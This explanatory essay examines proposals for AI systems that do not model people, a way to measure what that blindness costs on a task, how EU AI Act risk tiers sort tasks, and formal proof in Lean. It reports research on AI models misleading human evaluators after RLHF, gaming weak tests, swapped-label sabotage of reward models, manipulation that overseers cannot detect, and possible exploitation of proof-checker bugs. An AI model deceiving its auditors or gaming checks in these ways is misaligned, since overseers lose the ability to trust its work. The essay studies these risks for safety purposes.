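# Task domains that can tolerate AI blindness to human impact

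## What it means for an AI to be blind to its effects on people

A human-blind AI is a proposed AI system whose model of the world leaves out people's minds and behaviour. AI safety researchers have suggested several versions, aiming to get useful work from a very powerful system without giving it the means to deceive or manipulate its operators. Such a system might prove theorems or design materials better than any human without modelling what its operators believe or how they would react to its work.

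An AI can use the same knowledge of people to protect them or to deceive them. If it can predict that reviewers skim the last pages of a long report, it can put a warning on page one or a flaw on page ninety. Without that knowledge, it is worse at deceiving people but also worse at foreseeing that its actions will hurt someone. How much that foresight matters depends on the task. A proof about prime numbers hardly requires it, while advice on a new tax consists largely of predicting how people will respond.

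### Minds, bodies, indifference and goals

A human model is any internal representation an AI has of how people think, choose, approve or behave. The term comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), which applies it to models learned from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences or approval, and to models that imitate other parts of human cognition. The paper roughly distinguishes people's actual preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection, from the procedures they use to evaluate things, usually with limited time and information. Human models capture the procedures. The paper's example is a very accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a predictor could predict every answer correctly and still miss what those people would want if they fully understood the outcome.

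AI systems differ in how detailed their human models are, and so in how blind they are. A timetable program that forecasts how many passengers will board at eight o'clock has a very simple human model, while a chatbot trained on much of the internet has a detailed one. A system may lack a human model because its designers excluded information about people or because its training never provided any.

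An AI that is blind to people's minds can still take account of their bodies. Suppose a chemist asks for a new solvent, and the specification (the explicit statement of what the output must satisfy) includes a toxicity limit for the vapour. To meet the limit, the system needs data on what the vapour does to lungs and livers, but not on what the workers who breathe it believe. A human-blind system cannot predict behaviour, such as whether those workers will wear their masks, so somebody has to put that information into the specification.

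An indifferent AI, unlike a blind one, can predict its effects on people but gives them no weight. Both might release the same harmful solvent, but only the indifferent system could predict that inspectors will reject its design and use that prediction to get the design past them. A better objective could repair an indifferent system, because it can already predict its effects on people, but instructing a blind system to avoid upsetting people would not help, because it cannot predict what upsets them.

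Finally, an AI can lack goals while knowing a great deal about people. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a system of this kind that Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero is building. The paper treats agency as a combination of affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and the design aims to limit the first two while pursuing the third. The system is meant to model everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior", and one intended use is to estimate whether an action would harm humans. The training data sharpen its knowledge of people because the designers rewrite each claim as something that a particular source said, so a thousand pages asserting that the Earth is flat teach the system about the people who write such pages. For safety, the designers rely on withholding any training signal about what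 the system's predictions led to, so that it cannot learn to slant them towards an outcome. A human-blind AI, by contrast, may well have goals but lacks the knowledge of people it would need to pursue them by deceit.

### Three proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, called his version of such an AI a "behaviorist genie". *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes an AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" is Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of orders rather than pursuing long-term aims on its own. *Task-directed AGI*, a companion entry, describes the behaviorist genie as having great material understanding, potentially enough to invent and deploy nanotechnology.

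The exclusion covers human minds, other AIs, distant alien civilisations and, in part, the genie itself. Arbital describes two ways to build such a system. One is a system that detects when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds and diverts it to the approved class. It must reliably recognise whenever it is modelling a human, including when it models something that humans partly affect. The other is a system that does not improve itself and uses known algorithms with little capacity for modelling people. According to the entry, the restriction is very severe, and most of the other problems of controlling such an AI would remain.

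In the discussion beneath *Task-directed AGI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that an AI could follow an order like "do no harm" without predicting what its user would call a harm. Yudkowsky proposed an easier requirement, that the AI affect as little as possible beyond its task and report any large effects it expects so that people can judge them. A genie could then make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society, though it would avoid some effects needlessly and ask some unnecessary questions. This seems reasonable for physical side effects. It helps much less with effects caused by people's reactions, such as a panic over a harmless smell, because a system blind to minds does not expect them and so cannot report them.

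Christiano also thought that preventing disaster requires only crude predictions about users. An AI does not need a subtle grasp of psychology to predict that users will not knowingly order their own deaths. Yudkowsky worried that they might do so unknowingly, because a powerful search for plans that the user would approve may turn up a fatal plan that the user approves by mistake.

Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute respectively, used worries of this sort to argue for more practical research on safe AI without human models. They proposed no particular system. Most practical safety work at the time included people in its basic set-up, for instance as judges of a debate between two AIs. They suggested that an AI which learns in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to acquire human models than one which learns from human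 text and video. They also wanted designers to decide early whether to model people, because they thought it should be done either very well or not at all, depending on whether it is a good idea.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into a training method called STEM AI. Developers train a model purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems. They then use transparency tools, which inspect the inner workings of a network, to check that the model does not represent anything outside those subjects. The hope is that the model will be good at solving problems but far less able to trick people than a system with complex models of their behaviour.

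Hubinger did not think the choice of problems would be enough. In the limit, the best STEM AIs would probably still acquire goals that put them at odds with humans, and a model that considers only its sandbox could create another model that considers the world outside it. The hope is that such developments are easier to prevent when a system does not model humans, partly because modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become agent-like itself. It is disputed whether any of these methods would produce real blindness, and how valuable a system would be if, by Hubinger's own account, it could not help align later AIs.

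### Audits, bugs and manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument concerns audits. In their example, a team has built a very capable system and wants it to design the mass transit network of a new city. The team is fairly confident that the system is safe, but not certain, so it runs the system in a sandbox on data for a fake city, and then on stranger fake cities to see how it copes with unfamiliar inputs. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Should the team now run the system on the real city's data and build the result?

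The team approves a design if it looks good to them, so whether approval is evidence that the design is good depends on whether the system has a model of humans. If the system only has knowledge about transport, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If the system also has knowledge of what reviewers find convincing, it can use that knowledge to make a bad design look good, and a search for approved designs will produce such designs wherever they are easier to compose than good ones.

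To illustrate the effect with made-up numbers, suppose half of all candidate designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Now suppose the system picks out bad designs that appeal to reviewers, so that they approve 60% of the bad ones. The probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the material. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of how well they know the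 material.

They concede that if the team rejects odd designs and debugs the system until the oddness disappears, the process still favours designs that fool the team, though the pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of debugging and not at every step of the search. They also concede that a transit network is an imperfect example, because it exists to carry people and so the task description itself contains information about them.

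There is evidence that training on approval has the predicted effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model towards outputs that people rate highly. They used two models, both small by present standards, and asked people to judge answers to reading questions within three minutes and computer programs within ten. In one set-up for the reading questions, training raised approval by 6.0 percentage points but barely changed correctness, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the share of wrong programs accepted rose by 18.3 points.

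In the programming experiment, the reward was a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, rather than a learned model of people. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The trained model wrote partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests, and it could have learned to do this without representing the evaluators' psychology. The study therefore supports the worry about AIs searching for whatever auditors approve, but it also suggests that removing human models from an AI will not solve the problem if training still rewards output for looking right.

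People can also rate newer systems lower when they are more accurate. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions on how far to agree with users. When a user kept pressing for a different answer, the version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, against 59.6% for the version without special instructions. Yet across two studies, the 398 participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than every other version. Because participants were rating how the assistant came across and were not looking for errors, the ratings don't show that people were fooled, only that a system which learns from such ratings could become less accurate.

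The next argument is that a team with a sound theory of safe AI might still make a mundane mistake in the code, which could change how the system's behaviour depends on its knowledge in ways nobody intended. Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that this knowledge not include what people want. Their toy example is a reversed sign, which makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective. If the objective is about human preferences, the system pursues what people least want, whereas if it is about abstract puzzles, the result is a nuisance or, at worst, a disaster unrelated to human desires.

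OpenAI researchers made this mistake the same year. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward a language model was learning to maximise. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty that keeps the text close to natural language, so the output stayed fluent. The researchers had told their human raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocuous the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

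The reward model, which predicts human approval in such training, is about the most literal human model in use. Developers train it on pairs of answers to a prompt x by reducing −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where a is the preferred answer, b is the rejected one, r is the score and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Swapping the labels on a pair has the same effect as reversing the sign of r. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) deliberately swapped the labels on 1,000 pairs of sound and harmful advice from a single domain, either medicine or finance. They then tested one reward model on 799 new pairs across eight domains. It never preferred the harmful advice before the change, but did so afterwards in 87.6% of pairs (medical training) or 97.6% (financial training), while its overall score on a standard benchmark fell by only about five points out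 of 84.

This was sabotage, and the inversion was far from total. On broad open-ended questions, the altered models preferred the harmful answer in only 17% and 37% of pairs. Still, a small error in a model of approval can spread well beyond its starting point and barely show up in ordinary tests. The argument about bugs depends on this kind of failure being possible.

Kumar and Garrabrant also list threats under bugs. If an AI accurately encodes human values and acts to satisfy them, outsiders can extract concessions by threatening those values. This seems to be the wrong category, because any agent with goals that others can thwart is open to threats, with or without a bug. That includes a blind AI, though a threat against it would have to target something other than human welfare.

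The essay's most quoted claim is that human modelling lies "very close to human manipulation in design space". A good psychological model of the people in charge makes it easier to hack into secure systems, hide one's activity and manipulate people. Some developers of human models share the concern. *HumanLLM* (2026) presents a method for training language models to simulate human psychology, including deference to authority and conformity, and its ethical statement warns that a faithful simulation is more capable of social engineering, though this was not measured. The essay's claim is too strong as it stands, because the timetable program has a human model and is nowhere near manipulating anyone. Closeness must depend on how rich the model is and on what else the system can do.

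Another worry is that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. Bostrom calls mistreating such a being "mind crime."

### What an overseer can tell apart

By 2021 Garrabrant had concluded that the essay left out the strongest reason for avoiding human models. That reason starts from a more exact account of what "close" means. Garrabrant's main concern had shifted from the risk that a system that models people might slide into manipulating them to the risk that an overseer inspecting the system's internals could not tell whether this had happened.

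One AI might word a warning so that a hurried operator will take it in, while another words it so that the operator will miss it. Both rely on the same forecast of how the operator reads, so an overseer who forbids only manipulation has to find the difference in the systems' internal workings. A ban on all thinking about people is easier to enforce, because the overseer only has to detect the subject matter, and thinking about physics should look quite different from thinking about an operator. Garrabrant guessed that twenty years of serious effort might produce tools that can distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people in a superintelligent system, but saw no hope of telling honest from manipulative thought about people.

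This argument avoids the difficulty raised by the programming result because it does not depend on blindness improving what training rewards. It does depend on overseers being able to identify a network's subject matter while remaining poor at identifying its intentions. Rohin Shah of DeepMind agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that models people, but was much more hopeful that oversight would be good enough.

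Blindness creates its own safety risk here. A system that does not learn from people how to reason has to discover how by other means, perhaps through a long search resembling evolution, and its reasoning may then be alien to the people who inspect it. Garrabrant accepted this, considered the two dangers different in kind, and did not claim to know which was greater.

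## Measuring how much a task depends on anticipating people

The cost of blindness is the safe performance that an AI loses on a task when its model of the world leaves people out. To measure it, compare two plans for the same task, one chosen by a planner with people in its model and one by an otherwise identical planner without them. The cost is the difference in how well the two plans would do in the real world:

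cost of blindness = E[U(plan chosen with people in the model)] − E[U(plan chosen without them)]

U is safe performance, which is success at the task minus any harm done along the way, and E is the expected value, the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. Both averages refer to the real world, where people do act, so the blind planner's own forecast of its success is irrelevant. A task is tolerant if blindness barely lowers the expected value of U.

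This measure is not standard. It adapts the value of information, which decision theorists use to work out how much learning something before making a choice should improve the expected outcome.

### The value of information

A rain forecast is useful to a walker only if it could change whether they take an umbrella, so even a perfectly accurate forecast has no value to someone who always carries one.

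Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, trace value of information to work by Howard in 1966 and apply it to AI systems. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. One variable is the decision and at least one is the utility, which the decision-maker tries to raise. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the decision-maker sees that variable before choosing. Such an observation is "material" if deleting its arrow lowers V\*, the highest expected utility that any way of choosing could achieve. An unobserved variable has value of information if adding an arrow from it to the decision would make it material. The value is the amount by which the new arrow raises V\*.

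One of their examples is a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. An applicant's school affects the quality of their education and so their grades, while gender affects nothing, so only the school has value of information. Race affects which school an applicant attended, so the best predictions vary with race even if the model never sees it, unless the university also withholds the school. A fact about people can therefore affect a system's outputs even when it is left out of the inputs.

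The arrows alone show that a variable is worthless if the decision-maker's existing observations block every route by which it could carry information about the utility. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for problems with a single decision, no test that uses only the arrows can rule out more variables than this one. If a route stays open, the variable could be valuable, but how valuable depends on the numbers. A marketing campaign has many routes from what people believe to the utility, but in a proof about prime numbers, no route runs from people's beliefs to whether each step follows from the last, so knowing those beliefs cannot help to make the proof valid.

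The value of information applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, because nobody can observe the consequences of a choice before making it. People's reactions to a plan are consequences of the plan, so it does not apply to them. A planner can learn in advance what sort of person a patient is, but not whether that patient will take a drug that no doctor has yet prescribed. The planner needs a model to predict that reaction, and the cost of blindness measures what happens when the model is missing.

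### Two drugs

Suppose a health service has to choose between two drugs, and each patient either takes the full course or takes nothing. Drug A cures 80% of those who take it, and 90% of patients take it. Drug B cures 90% of those who take it, but it has unpleasant side effects and only 60% take it.

A planner whose model leaves out patients' behaviour assumes that everyone complies. It predicts cure rates of 80% for A and 90% for B, so it picks B. Only 60% of patients comply with B, so the actual cure rate is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. A planner that accounts for average compliance rates picks A, with which 90% comply, and cures 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Blindness to behaviour lowers the cure rate by 18 percentage points, a quarter of what the better plan achieves.

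Suppose the patients fall into two groups of equal size. In the steady group, 95% of patients take whichever drug they are given. In the wary group, 85% take A but only 25% take B. The averages are still 90% and 60%. A planner that can tell the groups apart gives B to the steady patients and cures 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of them. It gives A to the wary patients and cures 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%. Overall, it cures 76.75%.

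| What the planner knows about patients | Its choice | Share cured |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it assumes that everyone complies | B for everyone | 54% |
| The average rate for each drug | A for everyone | 72% |
| The rates for each group, and who belongs to which | B for steady patients, A for wary ones | 76.75% |

The last 4.75 points are the value of knowing a patient's group. The planner given only the averages has not observed the groups, but its model still includes patients' behaviour, so it can account for the uncertainty and make the best choice available. The blind planner has no variable for how many patients will take B, so it plans as if all of them will. Omitting a variable from a model is therefore different from failing to observe it, and in this example the omission loses almost four times as many points.

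A list of which patients are steady and which are wary would not help the blind planner either, because nothing in its model connects that information to cures. It would still prescribe B to everyone and cure 54%.

A more cautious assumption about how many patients take their medication would not fix the blind planner's mistake. If it assumed that 70% of patients take either drug, it would compare 56% with 63% and still pick B. Any single rate for both drugs leads to the same choice. The planner needs to know how the rates differ between the drugs, and they differ only because of how patients react to each one.

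People can also affect a result a great deal without causing the blind planner to make a worse choice. B is the better drug whenever more than 80% of patients take it, since at 80% it cures 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, the same as A. If 85% took it, B would cure 76.5%, and both planners would choose it. Patients who skipped the drug would go uncured, but knowing about them would not change the prescription. However, the blind planner would still forecast a 90% cure rate, which would mislead anyone who used it to decide how many hospital beds to keep free.

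In that same case, a planner with a mistaken human model could do worse than a blind one. If its model predicted that only 60% of patients take B, it would choose A and cure 72%, which is 4.5 points fewer than the blind planner. So to measure how much a task depends on people, the comparison needs a planner that has an accurate human model and honestly pursues the stated aim. The loss from blindness then can't be negative, because a planner with an accurate human model can always choose the blind planner's plan. The measure leaves out any protection against deceit that blindness might bring, which someone deciding whether to build such a system would have to weigh against the loss.

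Finally, people can supply the missing fact. If the specification gives cures per hundred prescriptions, as clinical trials do when they count everyone assigned to a treatment, the blind planner compares 72 with 54 and picks A without needing the reason for the difference. How much blindness worsens the result therefore depends on the specification as well as the task. This remedy works for behaviour that somebody has already measured and that will stay the same, but not for reactions to something new, which is often what people want a powerful AI to invent.

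### Where people enter a task

A task can involve people in its statement, in the setting where someone carries it out, or in the use of its result. A new lock for a block of flats involves them in all three. The landlord may ask for a lock that tenants will find easy to understand. Tenants who find the lock slow may wedge the door open. The landlord may later use the lock to shut out a tenant who complained about the heating.

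A task statement usually refers to people through words such as "easy", "fair" or "comfortable", which depend on somebody's judgement. An engineer can often replace such a word with a physical requirement, for instance that the key must turn with less than a certain force. How much the AI's blindness matters then depends on how much of the original meaning the replacement loses. Some information about people always remains, as Rohin Shah pointed out in a 2021 conversation with Scott Garrabrant, because an AI needs to know something about what people want in order to do anything they like. A requirement about key-turning force contains a little of that information, but it does not describe how tenants think.

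A plan carried out in the world can meet a perfect specification and still fail because of how people behave, as the wedged door does. Drug B's chemistry works, but the drug fails because patients don't take it. This part of the loss shrinks if the plan runs where people cannot disturb it, such as inside a computer or a sealed reactor, or if somebody measures people's behaviour beforehand and includes the figures in the specification.

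The use of a result is harder to deal with, because the harm comes after the plan has succeeded. Blindness adds to that harm only if a planner that foresaw the use could have reduced the harm, for example by adding a way for tenants to open the door from outside, warning the housing authority or declining the job. If none of its options would have made any difference, a blind planner does no worse and the harm due to blindness is zero, however terrible the use. The result may still be too dangerous to produce, but giving the AI a human model would not remove that danger.

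Judging whether a task is tolerant requires looking at its statement, its surroundings and its use, because it may involve no people in one of these and many in another. A mathematical method for quickly factoring large numbers mentions nobody, and nobody's behaviour affects whether it works. But much of the encryption that protects bank transfers relies on such factoring being slow, so using the method could harm millions.

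### Checkability, difficulty, stakes and narrowness

Many of the tasks that seem most likely to tolerate blindness to human impact are technical, so the effect of this blindness is easy to confuse with the effects of other properties that technical tasks share.

How easily a result can be checked is a poor measure of how much a task depends on anticipating people. A computer can check a formal proof without consulting anybody, but clicks on a website are at least as easy to count as the steps of a proof are to check. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that chooses posts to show a user in order to get as many clicks as possible. Without a model of the user's interests, it could only guess which posts to show. Conversely, nobody can check a forecast of the Sun's behaviour a billion years from now by waiting for the result, yet human decisions are unlikely to affect that behaviour.

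A task's difficulty doesn't show how much it depends on anticipating people, either. Even the best computers can't predict the exact swirls of a turbulent fluid, though the problem doesn't involve people. Most adults can work out which cousins to seat apart at a wedding, which depends entirely on anticipating how people will behave.

How much a task depends on anticipating people is separate from how important it is. Calculating how hard to push an asteroid so that it misses the Earth could save everyone alive, but the answer depends on masses and velocities. Choosing a leaving present for a colleague hardly matters, but somebody who knows nothing about the colleague will probably choose badly. Both properties matter when someone has to decide whether a given loss is acceptable. For a drug that doctors prescribe to ten million patients, even a loss of a tenth of a percentage point means 10,000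 missed cures, so the loss is worth stating both as a share of what the better plan would achieve and in absolute terms.

A narrow task can still depend on anticipating people. A polygraph is used only to detect lying, but that requires some model of how liars react. Hubinger's STEM AI would cover an enormous range of technical subjects, yet it might perform almost as well on many of them without any knowledge of people.

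### The task and the source of feedback

Shah made a related claim in the conversation with Garrabrant. He imagined a scale from 0 to 10 for how much an AI system models people, and argued that a system's position depends mainly on what its developers want it to do and less on where its training feedback comes from. On this view, a system that learns physics from human graders may learn little about people, while a system that learns to sell things will learn a lot about them even if a computer does all the grading.

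Training strengthens whatever improves performance. If blindness to people greatly reduces performance on a task, training will favour a system that forms a model of them. If blindness doesn't reduce performance, such a model gives no advantage on the task itself, though it may still give one if the graders are people whom the system can learn to please.

Shah conceded during the conversation that feedback matters more than originally claimed, at least for systems that do physics. Shah guessed, with deliberately invented figures, that process feedback, which judges how a system reached its answer, might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but raise it by only 1% in a sales or marketing system. The physics system may still have very little information about people after a tenfold increase, so the concession doesn't change the ranking of tasks. Garrabrant, however,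 thought that even a small amount of such information might bring a system closer to manipulation.

The claim also leaves out the data a system learns from before it receives any feedback. A language model trained on much of the internet has a detailed model of people, even when it is working on a physics problem that doesn't require one. If blindness barely reduces performance on a task, the task gives a system little reason to model people, but the system may still model them. Shah was generally sceptical of building AI without human models, but still thought it worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. That recommendation depends on what tasks require, not on any technique for producing blindness.

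### Knowing about people and influencing them

A task that rewards knowledge of people does not necessarily reward influence over them. Information about which school an applicant attended helps the grade predictor, but its prediction can't change the school. The system that chooses posts, however, can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on next. Its designers want it to suit each user's interests without using polarising content to make the user's clicks more predictable. Everitt and colleagues say a system has an instrumental control incentive when it can raise its utility by influencing some variable, in this case the user's opinions.

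Blindness greatly impairs both the predictor and the recommender if they get most of the information they need from their models of people. But changing people can improve only the recommender's performance. A measure of dependence therefore identifies tasks that blindness would impair, but whether manipulation would improve performance on them needs a separate assessment. Marketing depends heavily on anticipating people and can also be done more effectively by manipulating them, so it is an especially poor candidate for a human-blind AI, and giving it to an AI that is not blind is especially worrying.

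### How the EU AI Act sorts tasks

The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, also sorts AI by use and sets rules accordingly. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from banned practices, such as harmful manipulation, to uses with minimal or no risk. The sorting is most detailed at the high-risk level, which brings requirements such as human oversight.

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, or because its use appears in Annex III. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces the list, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Each area includes specific uses, such as filtering job applications or judging whether somebody qualifies for public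 benefits.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk level even though their use is on the list. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* text, an exempt system must not pose a significant risk of harm and must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for a later assessment.

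The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of narrow procedural tasks. A system may sort school applications by the year of study each applicant wants to enter, provided it does not evaluate the applicants. In a visa office, a system may convert scanned documents into text, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it labels documents as more or less useful, hides some of them or suggests how credible they are.

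This boundary falls close to the point where an AI blind to human impact would begin to perform worse. Finding exact duplicates requires only a comparison of files, while judging which document will be useful requires some idea of how an official will weigh it. But the Commission draws the line there because a score or ranking can influence a decision about somebody's life, so its classification does not always match how much a task depends on anticipating people. A controller that keeps the pressure in a gas network within safe limits could count as a high-risk safety component even if it needs only pressure readings. Product advertising depends almost entirely on anticipating people, yet Annex III does not list it, although it does list the targeting of job advertisements. Annex III also leaves out tools that organise a political campaign's logistics if voters are not directly exposed to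 their output, though such tools might still have to predict how many volunteers will turn up.

The Act comes closest to regulating human models in its rule on profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. A system with a use listed in Annex III never qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people. In the drug example, using a patient's records to predict whether they belong to the wary group is probably profiling, but knowing that 60% of patients take drug B is not, because it evaluates nobody in particular. A ban on profiling would therefore lose the last 4.75 points, while complete blindness would also lose the other 18.

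The European Commission also wants providers to assess linked components, including AI agents that work together, as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The harm from blindness should likewise be assessed across the whole task, because a task can be unable to tolerate blindness even when each of its steps can. Suppose one program ranks drugs by how well they work in patients who take them, and another prescribes the top-ranked drug. The first correctly ranks B above A, and the second prescribes B as instructed. But fewer patients take B, so the programs cure 54% of patients when they could have cured 72%.

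Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot lower a system's risk class just by requiring a person to check its work, because the class depends on the system's intended purpose. Human review can still reduce the harm from blindness if the reviewer has information the system lacks. For example, a doctor who has watched patients give up on drug B could overrule the blind planner and prescribe drug A.

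The Act's categories are also a poor guide to harm from the use of a result because they rely on intended purpose. The European Commission distinguishes the intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and sales materials, from foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside it. Providers cannot always avoid the high-risk category by choosing a convenient description. A general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. But a system with one harmless and honestly described purpose does not become high-risk because a customer might use its output for something else.

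As of December 2026, the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The rules for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The European standards bodies had published only one such standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and merely buy time.

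The guidelines are also late. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft for consultation until 19 May. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III, remove them or change the conditions for exemption, so the limits of the exemption for narrow procedural tasks may change before any company has to follow them.

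## Formal proof and the accuracy of its statements

Mathematical proof is one of the strongest candidates for a task that can tolerate this blindness, because a proof's validity depends only on its premises and the rules of logic. But mathematicians have usually judged validity by reading, and a persuasive proof can contain a mistake. A formal proof spells out every step in enough detail for a computer to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes this as exhaustive checking at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic.

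A proof assistant is a program that does this checking. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Lean's library, Mathlib, as the main reason for using it. Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use.

### How Lean checks a proof

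Lean treats a statement as a type, or kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. To prove a statement, somebody constructs such an object, called a proof term. A small program, the kernel, then works out the term's type by fixed rules and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement.

Here is a complete Lean proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

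```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement that, for any two claims p and q, a proof h of "p and q" yields a proof of "q and p". The second line is the proof term, where `h.right` is the proof of q taken from h and `h.left` is the proof of p. The rule `And.intro` turns a proof of X and a proof of Y, in that order, into a proof of "X and Y". Here X is q and Y is p, so the term has the type "q and p", which matches the statement. If `h.left` came before `h.right`, the term would have the type "p and q", and Lean would reject it, however obvious the theorem is to a reader.

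Longer proofs may need millions of steps, but the kernel checks them in the same way. Whether it accepts a proof depends on the statement, the proof term, and the definitions and axioms behind them, none of which changes with what a mathematician believes, hopes or finds convincing. Once the statement is fixed, even a perfect model of every living mathematician could not make an invalid proof valid, so an AI's blindness to human impact does almost no harm to the correctness of its proofs.

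Knowledge of people might still help a system find a proof faster. Someone who knows how examiners think can guess which trick will solve a competition problem. This knowledge could affect whether a system finds a proof in the time available, but not whether the proof is valid.

Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about designs that win over their reviewers does not apply to the kernel, because a proof cannot persuade it. A proof could still exploit a bug in the kernel, and blindness to people would not prevent this, because exploiting a bug takes knowledge of software. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that newly found bugs in the Lean kernel and other proof checkers spiked briefly in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a difficult proof. Breitner had not seen any AI agent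 try this without being explicitly asked to.

Lean's developers recommend running each important proof through several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Breitner wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes standard set theory is sound, which few mathematicians doubt.

### Three proofs from 2026

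Between September and November 2026, AI systems wrote three computer-checked proofs on a far larger scale than human formalisers had ever reached. For comparison, Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 500,000 lines and 20 years of human work.

The earliest of the three was a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, so the task was to translate known mathematics into Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

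Anthropic gave the result to Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who was leading a five-year project to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, reports that all 13.4 million lines then compiled. Buzzard also ran Comparator, a tool that tests whether the theorem in the code is the intended one, and the proof passed.

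In October, the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of these groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents also found 34 noteworthy problems in the published argument, which human readers had accepted for decades. The most substantial concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that their proof takes a different route around this problem. Lean's kernel checked every logical step of the replacement.

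The Riemann hypothesis, unlike the other two, was an open problem. It is the claim that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood family. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean and also covered the generalised hypothesis for a wider class of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

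A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof against four criteria. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the proved theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Finally, several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof, working from an inert export so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

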